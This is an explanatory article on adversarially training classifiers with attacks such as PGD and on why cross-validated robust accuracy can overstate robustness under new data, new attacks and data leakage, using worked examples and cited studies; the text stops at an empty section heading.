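# Testing whether an adversarially trained classifier stays robust on new data and against new attacks

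## Adversarial training, robust accuracy and cross-validation explained

Adversarial training is a way of building a machine-learning classifier that stays correct when someone alters its input to fool it. The developer repeatedly attacks the classifier during training and corrects it on the altered inputs. To check whether this worked, the developer attacks the finished classifier on inputs that were not in the training data and measures the percentage it still gets right. This measurement often uses cross-validation, which rotates the part of a dataset used for testing. The resulting percentage describes one dataset and one attack, but people who rely on the classifier usually want to know how it will do on data gathered elsewhere or later, and against attacks that nobody tried on it.

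### Classifiers, adversarial examples and threat models

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, a program file or a loan application, and returns one label from a fixed list. The computer represents each input as a row of numbers (pixel brightnesses, say, or an applicant's income and debts), so every possible input is a point in a space with one dimension per number. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes the classifier as dividing this space into regions with different labels. The decision boundary is the surface where two regions meet. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to reduce the average loss over examples with known labels. The loss measures error and is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability.

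A classifier trained like this can be very accurate and still easy to fool. An adversarial example is an input designed to make the classifier err. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, show a photograph of a pig that a network labels an airliner once noise too faint for a person to see is added. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain that most neural networks tolerate a lot of random noise, but for virtually any input, a very small change in some direction crosses the decision boundary, and the attacker looks for that direction. The problem is older than modern neural networks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates adversarial examples against the linear classifiers in spam filters to 2004.

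An attack is a procedure that alters an input to make the classifier err. A threat model is the set of alterations an attacker is allowed, together with the attacker's knowledge and access. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, add the attacker's goal to this definition. For example, the maker of a malware detector may care only about malicious files that pass as harmless, not about harmless files that look malicious. They also argue that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

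NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything, while in a black-box attack the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall between the two.

The inputs an attacker may change depend on the setting. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict whether a borrower will repay. They let the attacker change only what an applicant could plausibly misstate, such as annual income, revolving debt or the purpose of the loan.

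### Three ways to limit an alteration

For images, researchers usually limit the size of the change. Write δ for the list of changes, one for each number in the input. Three measures of its size are common:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, ignoring sign.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the old input and the new one: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
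- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of all the changes, again ignoring sign.

The change δ = (0.3, −0.3) has size 0.3 in ℓ∞, about 0.42 in ℓ2 and 0.6 in ℓ1. A threat model specifies one norm and a budget, usually written ε, which is the largest size δ may have in that norm.

The three limits lead to different alterations. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can change every pixel a little and has no reason to leave any unchanged. An ℓ1 budget limits the total change, so the attacker does best to concentrate it on the few pixels that matter most. Budgets in different norms can't be compared directly. A 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 allows a total change of about 235 in ℓ1.

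None of these limits describes real attackers very well. Someone disguising malware, for example, can change as much of the file as they like, as long as it still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but defend the limits because they are precise enough to test. They argue that a classifier that fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones, though one that passes the bounded test may still fail the realistic one.

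### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the expected loss L small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the loss small after an attacker has done the worst that the threat model permits:

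min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y its true label, S the set of allowed alterations, and E the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the classifier to withstand it. If a developer could solve both exactly and bring the result close to zero, almost no allowed alteration of inputs from the same source as the data would fool the classifier, however the attacker found it.

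Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network of useful size, so the developer approximates the solution with a particular attack. For each batch of training examples, the developer attacks every example using the classifier's current parameters, then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the altered inputs, keeping their correct labels. Danskin's theorem implies that an update computed at the worst-case input is the right one for the whole min-max problem. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked inputs still fell steadily.

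The method has costs. NIST lists lower accuracy on unaltered inputs and the expense of generating new adversarial examples throughout training. (Domain-adversarial training, in spite of its name, is a different technique, which makes features from different data sources look alike. It involves no altered inputs.)

### Projected gradient descent

The usual attack for the inner problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs white-box access because it uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives how fast the loss would rise if each number in the input increased. PGD works as follows under an ℓ∞ budget ε.

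1. Random start. Pick a random point in the allowed set, that is, change each number in the input by a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Gradient step. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every number by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
3. Projection. If any number now lies more than ε from its original value, pull it back to the nearest permitted value.
4. Repeat the gradient step and the projection a set number of times.

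In symbols, one round is

x(t+1) = clip( x(t) + α · sign(∇L), x − ε, x + ε ),

where ∇L is the gradient at x(t) and clip performs the projection. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε from the original input and stops. For an ℓ2 budget, as Chan (2020) shows for the one-step attack, the step follows the gradient itself, divided by its length, in place of the signs. The ℓ2 projection shrinks the whole change until its length is ε.

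Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses for each image were similar. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better than PGD. Researchers have since adopted stronger attacks for final tests. For example, *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) uses PGD to monitor training but AutoAttack, a suite of attacks, to test the finished models.

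Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after a specified attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, using seven PGD steps of size 2 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. This network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for an ordinarily trained one. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD with the same budget. Because robust accuracy depends on the attack and its budget, a figure quoted without them means little.

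### A worked example

A linear classifier with two inputs and weights (2, −1) is small enough to attack by hand. It answers "positive" whenever the score, the weighted sum of the inputs, is above zero. For the input (1, 0.5), the score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. The correct label in this example is "positive", so the attacker wants to push the score below zero.

With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the attacker can change each number by up to 0.3. Lowering the first and raising the second both reduce the score, so the altered input is (0.7, 0.8). Its score is 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6, and the label stays the same. With a budget of 0.6, the altered input is (0.4, 1.1), the score is 0.8 − 1.1 = −0.3, and the label flips.

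PGD reaches the same answer in three steps. With a budget of 0.3, a step size of 0.2 and a random start at (1.1, 0.3), the score begins at 1.9, which is higher than the original score. The first step moves the point to (0.9, 0.5), with a score of 1.3, and the second moves it to (0.7, 0.7), with a score of 0.7. The third would move it to (0.5, 0.9), which is 0.5 away from the original first number and 0.4 away from the second. Both changes exceed the budget, so projection moves the point back to (0.7, 0.8), which has the score of 0.6 found above.

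If the attacker's budget of 0.6 is instead measured in ℓ1, it limits the total change across both numbers. The best attack uses all of it on the first number, which has the larger weight. The altered input is (0.4, 0.5) and the score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the label does not flip, as it did when the same budget was measured under the previous limit.

Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, give the general rule for linear classifiers. The worst-case fall in the score is the attack budget multiplied by the size of the weights, measured in the dual of the norm that limits the attacker. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are each other's duals, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

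| Limit on the attacker | Size of the weights (2, −1) in the dual norm | Score after a budget of 0.6 | Budget at which the score reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 3 | −0.3 | 0.50 |
| ℓ2 | 2.24 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| ℓ1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.75 |

The rule also shows that adversarial training of such a classifier favours weights that are small in the dual norm, so the weights it favours depend on the attack. Two other sets of weights, (1.5, 0) and (1, 1), also give the input (1, 0.5) a score of 1.5. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6, the first keeps a score of 0.6 and the second only 0.3. Under an ℓ1 budget of 0.6, the first again keeps 0.6, but the second keeps 0.9. Training against ℓ∞ changes would therefore favour the first classifier, and training against ℓ1 changes the second. This dependence on the attack appears even in a linear classifier, the simplest case, although the arithmetic does not carry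 over exactly to neural networks, which are not linear.

### K-fold cross-validation with an attack

When the data is split only once into a training part and a test part, the test result depends partly on which records happen to land in each. K-fold cross-validation reduces this effect. The developer divides the data into k parts of about equal size, called folds, and trains k classifiers, each on all the folds but one. Each classifier is tested on the remaining fold, and the k results are averaged, so every record is used for testing exactly once. In the stratified version, each fold has the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, which helps when one label is rare.

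To combine this with adversarial training, developers usually choose one attack with one budget, for instance PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. For each fold they

1. train a classifier on the other k − 1 folds, with the chosen attack inside the training loop;
2. fix its parameters and run the same attack, at the same budget, on every record in the remaining fold;
3. record the share of altered records that the classifier still labels correctly.

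The cross-validated robust accuracy is the mean of the robust accuracies from the k folds. It estimates how accurate the classifier would be on new records from the same pool under the same attack. The developer has to recompute the attack in every fold because it depends on the gradients of that fold's classifier. An alteration that fools one of the k classifiers may well not fool another.

Niewzwaag and colleagues ran a version of this protocol with five stratified folds on a dataset of nearly 400,000 loans. They used a milder form of adversarial training than the min-max kind, mixing 20% attacked records with 80% unaltered ones. They also tested each model against attacks it had not been trained on, which the usual protocol omits. Neural networks trained on FGSM or PGD reached accuracies of 0.867 to 0.882 on loans altered by those two attacks.

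That is higher than the 0.822 an ordinarily trained network scored on unaltered loans. A worst-case attacker can always leave an input alone, so a worst-case attack can never raise a model's accuracy. Unless adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered loans by as much, the attack was making some loans easier to classify. One plausible reason is that it pushed records towards the label "fully paid", which doesn't reduce accuracy when the borrower did pay.

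### Dataset shift and threat shift

The conditions a classifier meets in use can differ from those in a test like this in two ways. One is dataset shift, where the data differ from the training data but the attack stays the same. In *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter treat this mismatch as a basic limitation of supervised learning. Suppose a lender trains a credit model on loans from years of low unemployment and still uses it in a recession. Applicants who cheat overstate their income as before, but incomes, debts and the reasons for default have changed.

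Threat shift occurs when the attack a classifier meets in use differs from the attack used in training, while the data stay the same. NIST describes a case involving a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake login pages that thieves use to collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without computing any gradients. NIST does not present the detector as adversarially trained, so the case is evidence of what attackers do, not of how well adversarial training works. But training such a detector on small PGD changes to every pixel would have prepared it for a different type of attack from the one it met.

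K-fold cross-validation usually doesn't test whether a classifier stays robust on data from a different distribution or against new attacks, because it splits one dataset at random and uses the same attack for training and testing.

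## What a cross-validated robust accuracy estimates

A developer who reports 90% robust accuracy from five-fold cross-validation has measured a specific quantity, often quite precisely. Defining that quantity exactly makes it possible to list every way it differs from the accuracy the classifier will have in use.

### The exact quantity

The n records come from a distribution P, and A is the attack. R(A, P) is a classifier's robust accuracy under A on new records from P.

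For every record i, exactly one of the k classifiers never trained on it. Call that classifier f(i). The cross-validated figure is

C = (1/n) · Σ 1[ f(i) labels the attacked version of record i correctly ],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

If the records are independent draws from P, the expected value of C is the robust accuracy, under A and on P, of a classifier trained on n(k − 1)/k records, averaged over all the training sets of that size that P might have produced. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) sets out the standard argument. Within any one split, the training and test records are independent samples, so the score from that split has this expected value. The average of several such scores has the same expected value, even if the splits depend on one another. The argument also applies under attack, because it holds for any way of scoring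 a classifier on a record, including 1 if the classifier gets the attacked record right and 0 if not.

The developer usually retrains on all n records and deploys that final classifier, which has more training data than the k classifiers tested. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, point out that cross-validation is therefore conservative for a model that improves with more data.

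The final classifier may also be better or worse than average because of its particular training set, and cross-validation is bad at detecting this. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for linear regression fitted by least squares, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error once the inputs are fixed. Cross-validating on a second dataset with the same inputs and freshly drawn outcomes would therefore estimate that model's error just as well as using the original data. The proof does not extend to neural networks, and even in linear regression, the difference between the fitted model's error and the average error stops mattering as the number of records grows and the number of features stays fixed.

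### Why more folds and repeats do not help

The argument about expected values requires that the held-out records differ from the training records only by chance. The usual condition is exchangeability, which means that reordering the records would not change their joint distribution. Random splitting ensures this within a pool of records, whatever the pool contains.

For the same reason, cross-validation cannot detect a change in the data or the attack. Suppose two lenders hold identical loan records and use the same attack for training and testing. One will keep lending to the same sort of applicant, while the other is about to open in a new country, where incomes are different and applicants misstate different things. Every statistic computed from the folds, including C, the fold scores and the interval, will be the same for both lenders, because the calculation doesn't take the second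 lender's plans into account.

Repeating the procedure with new random folds does have a use. O'Connell and Speiser show that when a developer averages r independent repeats,

Var(C) = sampling variance + (split noise)/r.

The sampling variance comes from which records happened to be in the dataset, and the split noise comes from which fold each record landed in. Repeating the cross-validation with new splits reduces only the split noise. Under fairly mild conditions, the leading term of the variance does not depend on the number of folds, k. Increasing k mainly brings the training sets closer to full size. All of these results assume independent draws from a single distribution P.

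Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial on biomedical data, warn that an estimate can be stable and still measure performance on the wrong task. In their example, 600 short brain recordings from 30 people contain only 30 independent cases if the claim is about new people. Repeating the validation makes the estimate less variable but doesn't change what it estimates. Similarly, repeating a PGD test a hundred times gives a steadier estimate of accuracy under PGD but no information about accuracy on blurred or rotated images.

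### From the reported figure to accuracy in use

Four more symbols are enough to connect C to what users care about. Let A+ be the strongest known attack within the same threat model as A, A* the attacks the classifier will meet in use, and Q the distribution of the data it will meet in use. From here on, R refers to the final classifier. The difference between the reported figure and the accuracy in use is then

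C − R(A*, Q) = [C − R(A, P)] + [R(A, P) − R(A+, P)] + [R(A+, P) − R(A*, P)] + [R(A*, P) − R(A*, Q)].

This is true by arithmetic, because every intermediate quantity is added once and subtracted once. The numbers in the table below are invented.

| Quantity | Invented value (%) | Gap to the next row (points) | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 90 | 2 | Errors in the estimate itself |
| R(A, P) | 88 | 18 | A stronger attack in the same threat model |
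| R(A+, P) | 70 | 25 | The attacks met in use |
| R(A*, P) | 45 | 15 | The data met in use |
| R(A*, Q) | 30 | | |

The gaps add up to 60 points, so a classifier with a reported robust accuracy of 90% is right 30% of the time in use.

C − R(A, P) is the ordinary estimation error. Chance can raise or lower C. Training on smaller sets tends to lower it, while leakage (information about the test records that reaches training) and choosing among models on the same folds tend to raise it.

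The gap R(A, P) − R(A+, P) measures how much testing with A overstates robustness because A misses alterations that its own threat model allows. If A finds no alteration that fools the classifier, the record counts as robust even when one exists. The gap can't be negative as long as A is among the attacks from which the strongest is chosen. Even R(A+, P) is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, since someone may later find a better attack.

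R(A+, P) − R(A*, P) is the effect of threat shift, with the data held at P. It is large and positive if real attackers use alterations outside the threat model, such as the cropping and masking in the phishing case that NIST described. It can also be negative, because fraudsters who guess which income figure to enter may do less damage than an optimised attack with full access to the model.

R(A*, P) − R(A*, Q) is the effect of dataset shift with the attack held at A*. People usually mean this gap when they ask whether a classifier "generalises", although it too can be negative if the new data are easier.

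The sizes of the last two gaps depend on whether one changes the attack or the data first. Suppose R(A+, Q) is 60%, another invented number. Changing the data first then lowers robust accuracy by 10 points, from 70% to 60%, and changing the attack afterwards lowers it by 30 more, to 30%. In the other order, the same 40-point loss splits into 25 points for the attack and 15 for the data. A claim that "most of the loss comes from new attacks" is therefore incomplete without saying what data the attacks were tried on.

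C appears only in the first bracket, so a developer can change the number of folds, repeat the splits and compute better intervals without learning anything about the other three brackets.

### How precise the figure is

The simplest confidence interval treats the n attacked records as independent trials. *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (2026) describes a case where this is exactly right: the learning procedure returns the same classifier whatever data it trains on. If that classifier has error rate p, the mean squared error of the cross-validated estimate is p(1 − p)/n for every k. With 10,000 records and a 10% error rate, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 10,000) = 0.003, and the 95% interval is ±1.96 × 0.003, or about ±0.6 percentage points.

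In the invented example, the interval runs from 89.4% to 90.6% and the accuracy in use is 30%. The statistics are sound and the interval is precise, but it estimates a different quantity from accuracy in use.

Even for its own quantity the interval may be too narrow. Real training procedures respond to their data, and the k classifiers share much of it. With five folds, any two classifiers have three quarters of their training records in common, and each record that tests one classifier helps to train the other four. Their errors are therefore correlated. If each fold has m records, the variance is

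Var(C) = σ²/n + ((m − 1)/n)·ω + ((n − m)/n)·γ,

where σ² is the variance of the score on a single record, ω is the covariance between two records in the same fold and γ is the covariance between two records in different folds. The simple interval keeps σ²/n and drops the rest.

The dropped terms can matter even when the covariances look negligible, because σ² is divided by n while the weights on ω and γ add up to almost one. For example, with 10,000 records in five folds, σ² = 0.09, and an invented value of 0.00001 for both ω and γ, the correlation is only about one in nine thousand. Yet the dropped terms more than double the variance and widen the interval from ±0.6 to ±0.85 percentage points.

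It would be natural to estimate ω and γ from the fold results and correct the interval. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for every distribution of data. The core of the proof is short. An unbiased estimator would have to be built from products of pairs of scores. If μ is the average score, the expected value of any such estimator has the form

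a(σ² + μ²) + b(ω + μ²) + c(γ + μ²).

To match the variance, a, b and c must equal 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n, which add up to 1. To eliminate μ², they must add up to 0, so no choice does both. The underlying difficulty is that one dataset gives only one value of C. Bengio and Grandvalet note that splitting the dataset again doesn't help, because the new splits are not independent of the old ones.

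In an experiment with ten-fold cross-validation of a linear regression with 30 inputs, σ² accounted for most of the estimate's variance once the samples were large, if the data had no outliers. With outliers, γ contributed as much as σ², even with 20 training examples per parameter.

Bates and colleagues simulated datasets with 90 records and 1,000 features, fitted a sparse logistic regression classifier to each and computed the usual 90% interval for its error. The intervals should have missed the true error 10% of the time but missed it 31% of the time. They needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. A modified procedure, which estimates the variance from many subsamples, brought the coverage close to the intended level in many of their examples.

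Later theory is somewhat more encouraging. The 2004 theorem rules out an estimator that is unbiased for every distribution, but it does not rule out estimators that become accurate as the dataset grows. Several researchers have since constructed such estimators under assumptions about the stability of training. Bates and colleagues caution that it is unclear how far these large-sample results apply to small samples. O'Connell and Speiser find that the simple interval is approximately right when the developer reports the same smooth loss that training minimises. That result does not cover robust accuracy, which counts correct labels and is not the loss that adversarial training minimises. *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* (2025) acknowledges that the theory of cross-validation is still unsettled, even though the method is so common.

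Many reports give the mean of the fold accuracies plus or minus their standard deviation, which is worse than any of these intervals. Baygin and colleagues point out that this range describes how much the fold accuracies differ and is not automatically an uncertainty interval, because the fold accuracies are correlated.

This matters much more for comparing two training methods whose scores differ by a point than for deciding whether a classifier is safe to deploy. If the factor of 1.6 from the logistic regression also applied to the example here, the interval would be ±0.9 points, still tiny compared with a gap of 60 points.

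### Choosing the best model on the same folds

The interval also assumes that the developer chose the model without looking at the scores. In practice, developers try different budgets, step sizes, network sizes and stopping times, and report whichever scored best. That model scored best partly because it is better and partly because it happened to suit these records.

A simple case illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose a developer compares 20 models, all with a true robust accuracy of 88%, and their cross-validated scores vary independently. With 10,000 records, each score has a standard error of about 0.3 points, and the best of the 20 will on average score about 88.6%. With 1,000 records, the best will on average score about 89.9%. Scores computed on the same folds tend to rise and fall together, so the real effect is usually smaller. The effect grows with the number of models tried,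 including those left out of the write-up.

Shulman (2026), in *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics*, calls the bias from picking the highest average a second layer of optimism, on top of any from the split itself. More repeats will not remove it if the developer keeps selecting this way.

The standard remedy is nested cross-validation. The developer holds out one outer fold, runs a complete cross-validation on the remaining data to choose a model, retrains that model on all the remaining data, and only then attacks it on the outer fold. The developer repeats this for each outer fold and averages the outer scores. The average estimates the performance of the whole procedure, including model selection. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 candidates, this takes 5 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 505 runs of adversarial training.

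Baygin and colleagues say nesting may add little when the developer fixes the model in advance and evaluates it once on a large, untouched test set. For adversarially trained neural networks, a single untouched test set will often be more realistic than nesting.

### What cross-validation can reveal about adversarial training

Cross-validation can detect problems that arise on new data from the same distribution, under the same attack. The clearest case is robust overfitting, in which further adversarial training makes a classifier more robust on its training data but less robust on new data from the same source.

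*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) documented the effect in a replication of the CIFAR-10 experiment by Mądry and colleagues, using the same ℓ∞ budget of 8 and testing with ten-step PGD. Robust accuracy on the test images peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates). By the end of training it had fallen to 48.6%, although the loss on attacked training images was still going down. This surprised people because ordinary neural networks usually improve on test data with longer training, or at least don't get worse.

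The pattern also appeared on other data. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget of 4 fell from 37.3% at its best to 14.5% at the end of training. On house-number images, it fell from 61.0% to 54.4%. Larger networks did better overall but still lost robustness late in training.

The finding changed how researchers compared methods. TRADES, a training method that balances accuracy on altered and unaltered inputs, had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, which people considered a substantial improvement over PGD training. Rice and colleagues found that plain PGD training did just as well if they stopped it at the right moment, so much of the apparent progress had come from the stopping time.

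They also tested whether choosing the stopping time on the test set had inflated the results. For a smaller network, they held out 1,000 training images and chose when to stop using only those. The chosen version had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the version that did best on the test set. Selecting on the test set therefore inflated the result by only 0.2 points in this case, but they still urged researchers to use separate validation sets.

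These experiments used the datasets' standard test sets, but cross-validation can expose the same problem because it also tests on held-out records from the same source. The developer has to record robust accuracy on both the training folds and the held-out fold throughout training, because a final measurement alone would show poor robustness but not that an earlier version was better. The developer should set aside part of each training portion to choose the stopping time, since using the held-out fold would bring back the selection problem.

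Later researchers have confirmed robust overfitting but not eliminated it. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that on CIFAR-10 it is severe at larger attack budgets and fairly mild at an ℓ∞ budget of 2. Proposed explanations include noisy labels and the way loss is distributed across training examples. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still lists robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training and reports that early stopping and averaging weights from different stages of training only partly solve it.

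Cross-validation can also show whether a robust classifier has too little training data. Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2018 that robust learning can need far more training data than ordinary learning. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) describes the 2018 result for a simple problem in which the points in each class are normally distributed. A fixed number of examples is enough for an ordinary classifier, however many dimensions the inputs have, but the number needed for robustness to ℓ∞ changes grows with the dimension. *Does Order Matter* (2026) treats the gap between robustness on training data and on test data as a persistent problem, and cites more recent arguments that some dependence on dimension is unavoidable unless the data have additional structure.

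A developer can check for a shortage of data by running cross-validation with two, five and ten folds, which train on 50%, 80% and 90% of the records. Each run gives an unbiased estimate of robust accuracy for its training size. If robust accuracy is still higher with 90% of the records than with 80%, more records from the same source would probably help, and the final classifier's robust accuracy is probably somewhat higher than C.

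More data may not improve accuracy on unaltered inputs in the same way. Chen and colleagues compared the loss of robust and ordinary classifiers on unaltered test data. For two simple kinds of data, they proved that the gap between the two first widens and later narrows as the training set grows if the attack is weak, but never closes if the attack is strong enough. When the classes are normally distributed, an attack is strong enough if its budget exceeds half the distance between the class averages on every feature. These results are for simple linear classifiers, so they show what can happen but don't predict what neural networks will do. They are still a good reason to measure both robust accuracy and accuracy on unaltered records at each training size.

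## Splitting the data so that test folds resemble deployment

Random folds can't show how a classifier will do on new people, new sites or later years. A developer whose data cover several people, sites or years can test this by keeping some of them out of training altogether. The score then reflects dataset shift but not new attacks.

### Four steps in order

1. Name the unit that will be new in use: a record, a person, a site, a period or a whole source of data.
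2. Put related records into groups that have to stay together.
3. Split the groups into training and test parts.
4. Generate the adversarial copies, separately within each part.

How to split the data depends on where the classifier will be used, which the data alone can't show. A hospital that will keep scanning its own patients needs a classifier that works on new scans, while a company selling to other hospitals needs one that works at new hospitals. The two should split the data differently even if they have exactly the same scans.

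| What will be new in use | What to hold out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Random records | A camera inspects more parts from the same production line |
| People | Every record of some people | A voice classifier gets new customers |
| Sites | Every record from some sites | A scan classifier goes to other hospitals |
| Periods | The latest records | A bank screens next year's loan applications |
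| Sources | Whole datasets | A detector built on public datasets starts reading one company's email |

Deployment data often differ from training data in two ways at once. A classifier used at other hospitals will also be used in later years, so the test fold that best resembles deployment contains the latest records from hospitals that were absent from training. This split wastes data. With ten hospitals and five years of records from each, holding out two hospitals in the last year leaves 8 × 4 = 32 hospital-years for training and 2 for testing. The other 16 go unused because they share either a hospital or a year with the test fold.

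For the second step, two records belong in the same group if they share something that records seen in deployment won't share with the training data. These links can form chains. Suppose loan applications A and B come from the same person, and B and C contain the same forged payslip. A and C share nothing directly, but B is linked to both, so all three have to stay in the same fold. Sometimes the links join most of a dataset into one or two huge groups, which leaves too few independent cases to test the claim.

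The third step is to assign each whole group to a single fold. Any procedure that learns from data, such as scaling the features or choosing when to stop training, comes after the split and uses only the training part.

The developer generates adversarial examples last, after splitting the data, using training records for the training attacks and test records for the test attacks. If a separate model generates the training attacks, it should also be trained only on the training part. Min-max adversarial training follows this order automatically because it generates new adversarial examples from each training batch. Test data can leak into training when a developer generates a file of adversarial examples once, adds it to the dataset, and then runs ordinary cross-validation on the enlarged dataset.

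### What happens when the copies come first

Suppose a developer labels ten emails by tossing a coin for each, so no classifier can expect to be right on more than half of new emails. An attack makes one slightly altered copy of each email, with the same label. The developer shuffles all 20 emails into five folds of four and uses a classifier that gives each test email the label of the most similar training email.

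Take the altered copy of email 3 when its fold is the test fold. The original email 3 is equally likely to be in any of the other 19 places, of which 3 are in the same fold and 16 are in the training data. With probability 16/19, or 84%, the classifier finds the original, copies its label and gets the answer right. Otherwise it is right half the time. Its expected accuracy is

16/19 + ½ × 3/19 = 92%.

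If the developer splits the ten emails before copying them, email 3 and its copy are always on the same side of the split, and the expected accuracy is 50%.

More copies make the problem worse. In a large dataset with five folds and four altered copies of each record, the chance that all of a test record's relatives are in its own fold is about (1/5)⁴, or 1 in 625, so nearly every test record has a close relative in the training data. Real classifiers don't depend on memorization as heavily as this one, so the inflation is usually smaller.

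It is still large enough to matter for neural networks. In *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) reviewed 30 papers from leading software-engineering venues on methods for testing these networks. Many of the methods alter existing inputs, called seeds, to find errors, and some then retrain the network on the altered inputs. Nine of the 30 papers included retraining. Seven of those evaluated the retrained network on the same seeds that had produced the retraining data, and two kept part of the test set separate. None followed the review's recommendation to generate the retraining data from the training set and save the whole test set for evaluation. The review covers a single research community, so it can't show how common the mistake is in work on adversarial training generally.

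Ghamizi and colleagues also measured the effect on CIFAR-10. They took four networks, three of them already adversarially trained, and trained them further on selected images and PGD-altered versions of them. They measured robust accuracy on 1,000 images under AutoAttack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8. One network's robust accuracy was 50.4% in the clean evaluation and 62.7% when the evaluation reused its seeds. Its accuracy on unaltered images rose from 88.0% to 95.2%.

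They tried three ways of selecting images on each network, and reusing the seeds raised measured robust accuracy in all twelve cases, by between 1.3 and 38.6 points. The largest increase was from 57.6% to 96.2%, for a network that had scored 63.4% before any further training. The clean evaluation shows that the extra training made this network less robust, although the leaky evaluation would have made it look almost fully robust.

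### Which leaks inflate scores most

Having copies of the same example in both the training and test data is one of many forms of leakage. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) compared the effects of different leaks on 2,047 public binary-classification tables, half of which have fewer than about 1,900 rows. Roth measured ordinary performance, without attacks or adversarial training.

The measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen positive record, such as a malicious file, higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two malicious files score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless files score 0.6 and 0.1. The malicious file scores higher in three of the four malicious-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only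 on the ranking, so it doesn't require an alarm threshold, the score above which a detector flags an input. Below, one point of AUC means 0.01.

Roth ran five-fold cross-validation twice on each dataset, with the same folds and random seeds. One run was correct and the other contained a single deliberate leak, so the difference in AUC was the effect of that leak. As a control, Roth compared pairs of correct runs with different seeds. The AUC of random forests, which average many decision trees, typically varied by about 0.003, so smaller effects may be noise. Before the experiments, Roth divided the collection of datasets into two halves, then looked for effects in the first half and checked them in the second. All the effects that could be checked reappeared.

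| Leak | Average inflation of AUC |
|---|---|
| Scaling features with statistics from all records | 0.000 |
| Using the test data to decide when to stop training | 0.008 |
| Replacing categories with their average label, computed from all records | 0.021 |
| Choosing the best of ten model settings on the test data | 0.040 |
| Duplicating records of the rarer class, at 2,000 records | 0.069 |

Scaling the data before splitting it, the mistake textbooks warn about most, made no measurable difference. Some of the 0.040 gain from choosing among ten settings is a real improvement, because the correct run used a setting picked at random. Roth estimates that about 90% of the gain at the typical dataset size came from exploiting noise.

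For adversarial training, the results on copies are the most relevant. When test records also appeared in the training data, scores were inflated more for algorithms that readily memorise individual records. The inflation was smallest for naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, and at higher rates of duplication it was largest for unrestricted decision trees. Near-copies also inflated scores. Some developers enlarge a rare class with SMOTE, which creates synthetic records part-way between existing ones. On 777 datasets, using SMOTE before the split inflated scores about as much as duplication did. An adversarial copy is also a near-copy with the original label, so making such copies before the split is probably not much safer. Roth tested no neural networks, but predicts that scores for those trained without safeguards against overfitting would be inflated at least as much as scores for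 random forests.

### When random folds are adequate, and when time order matters

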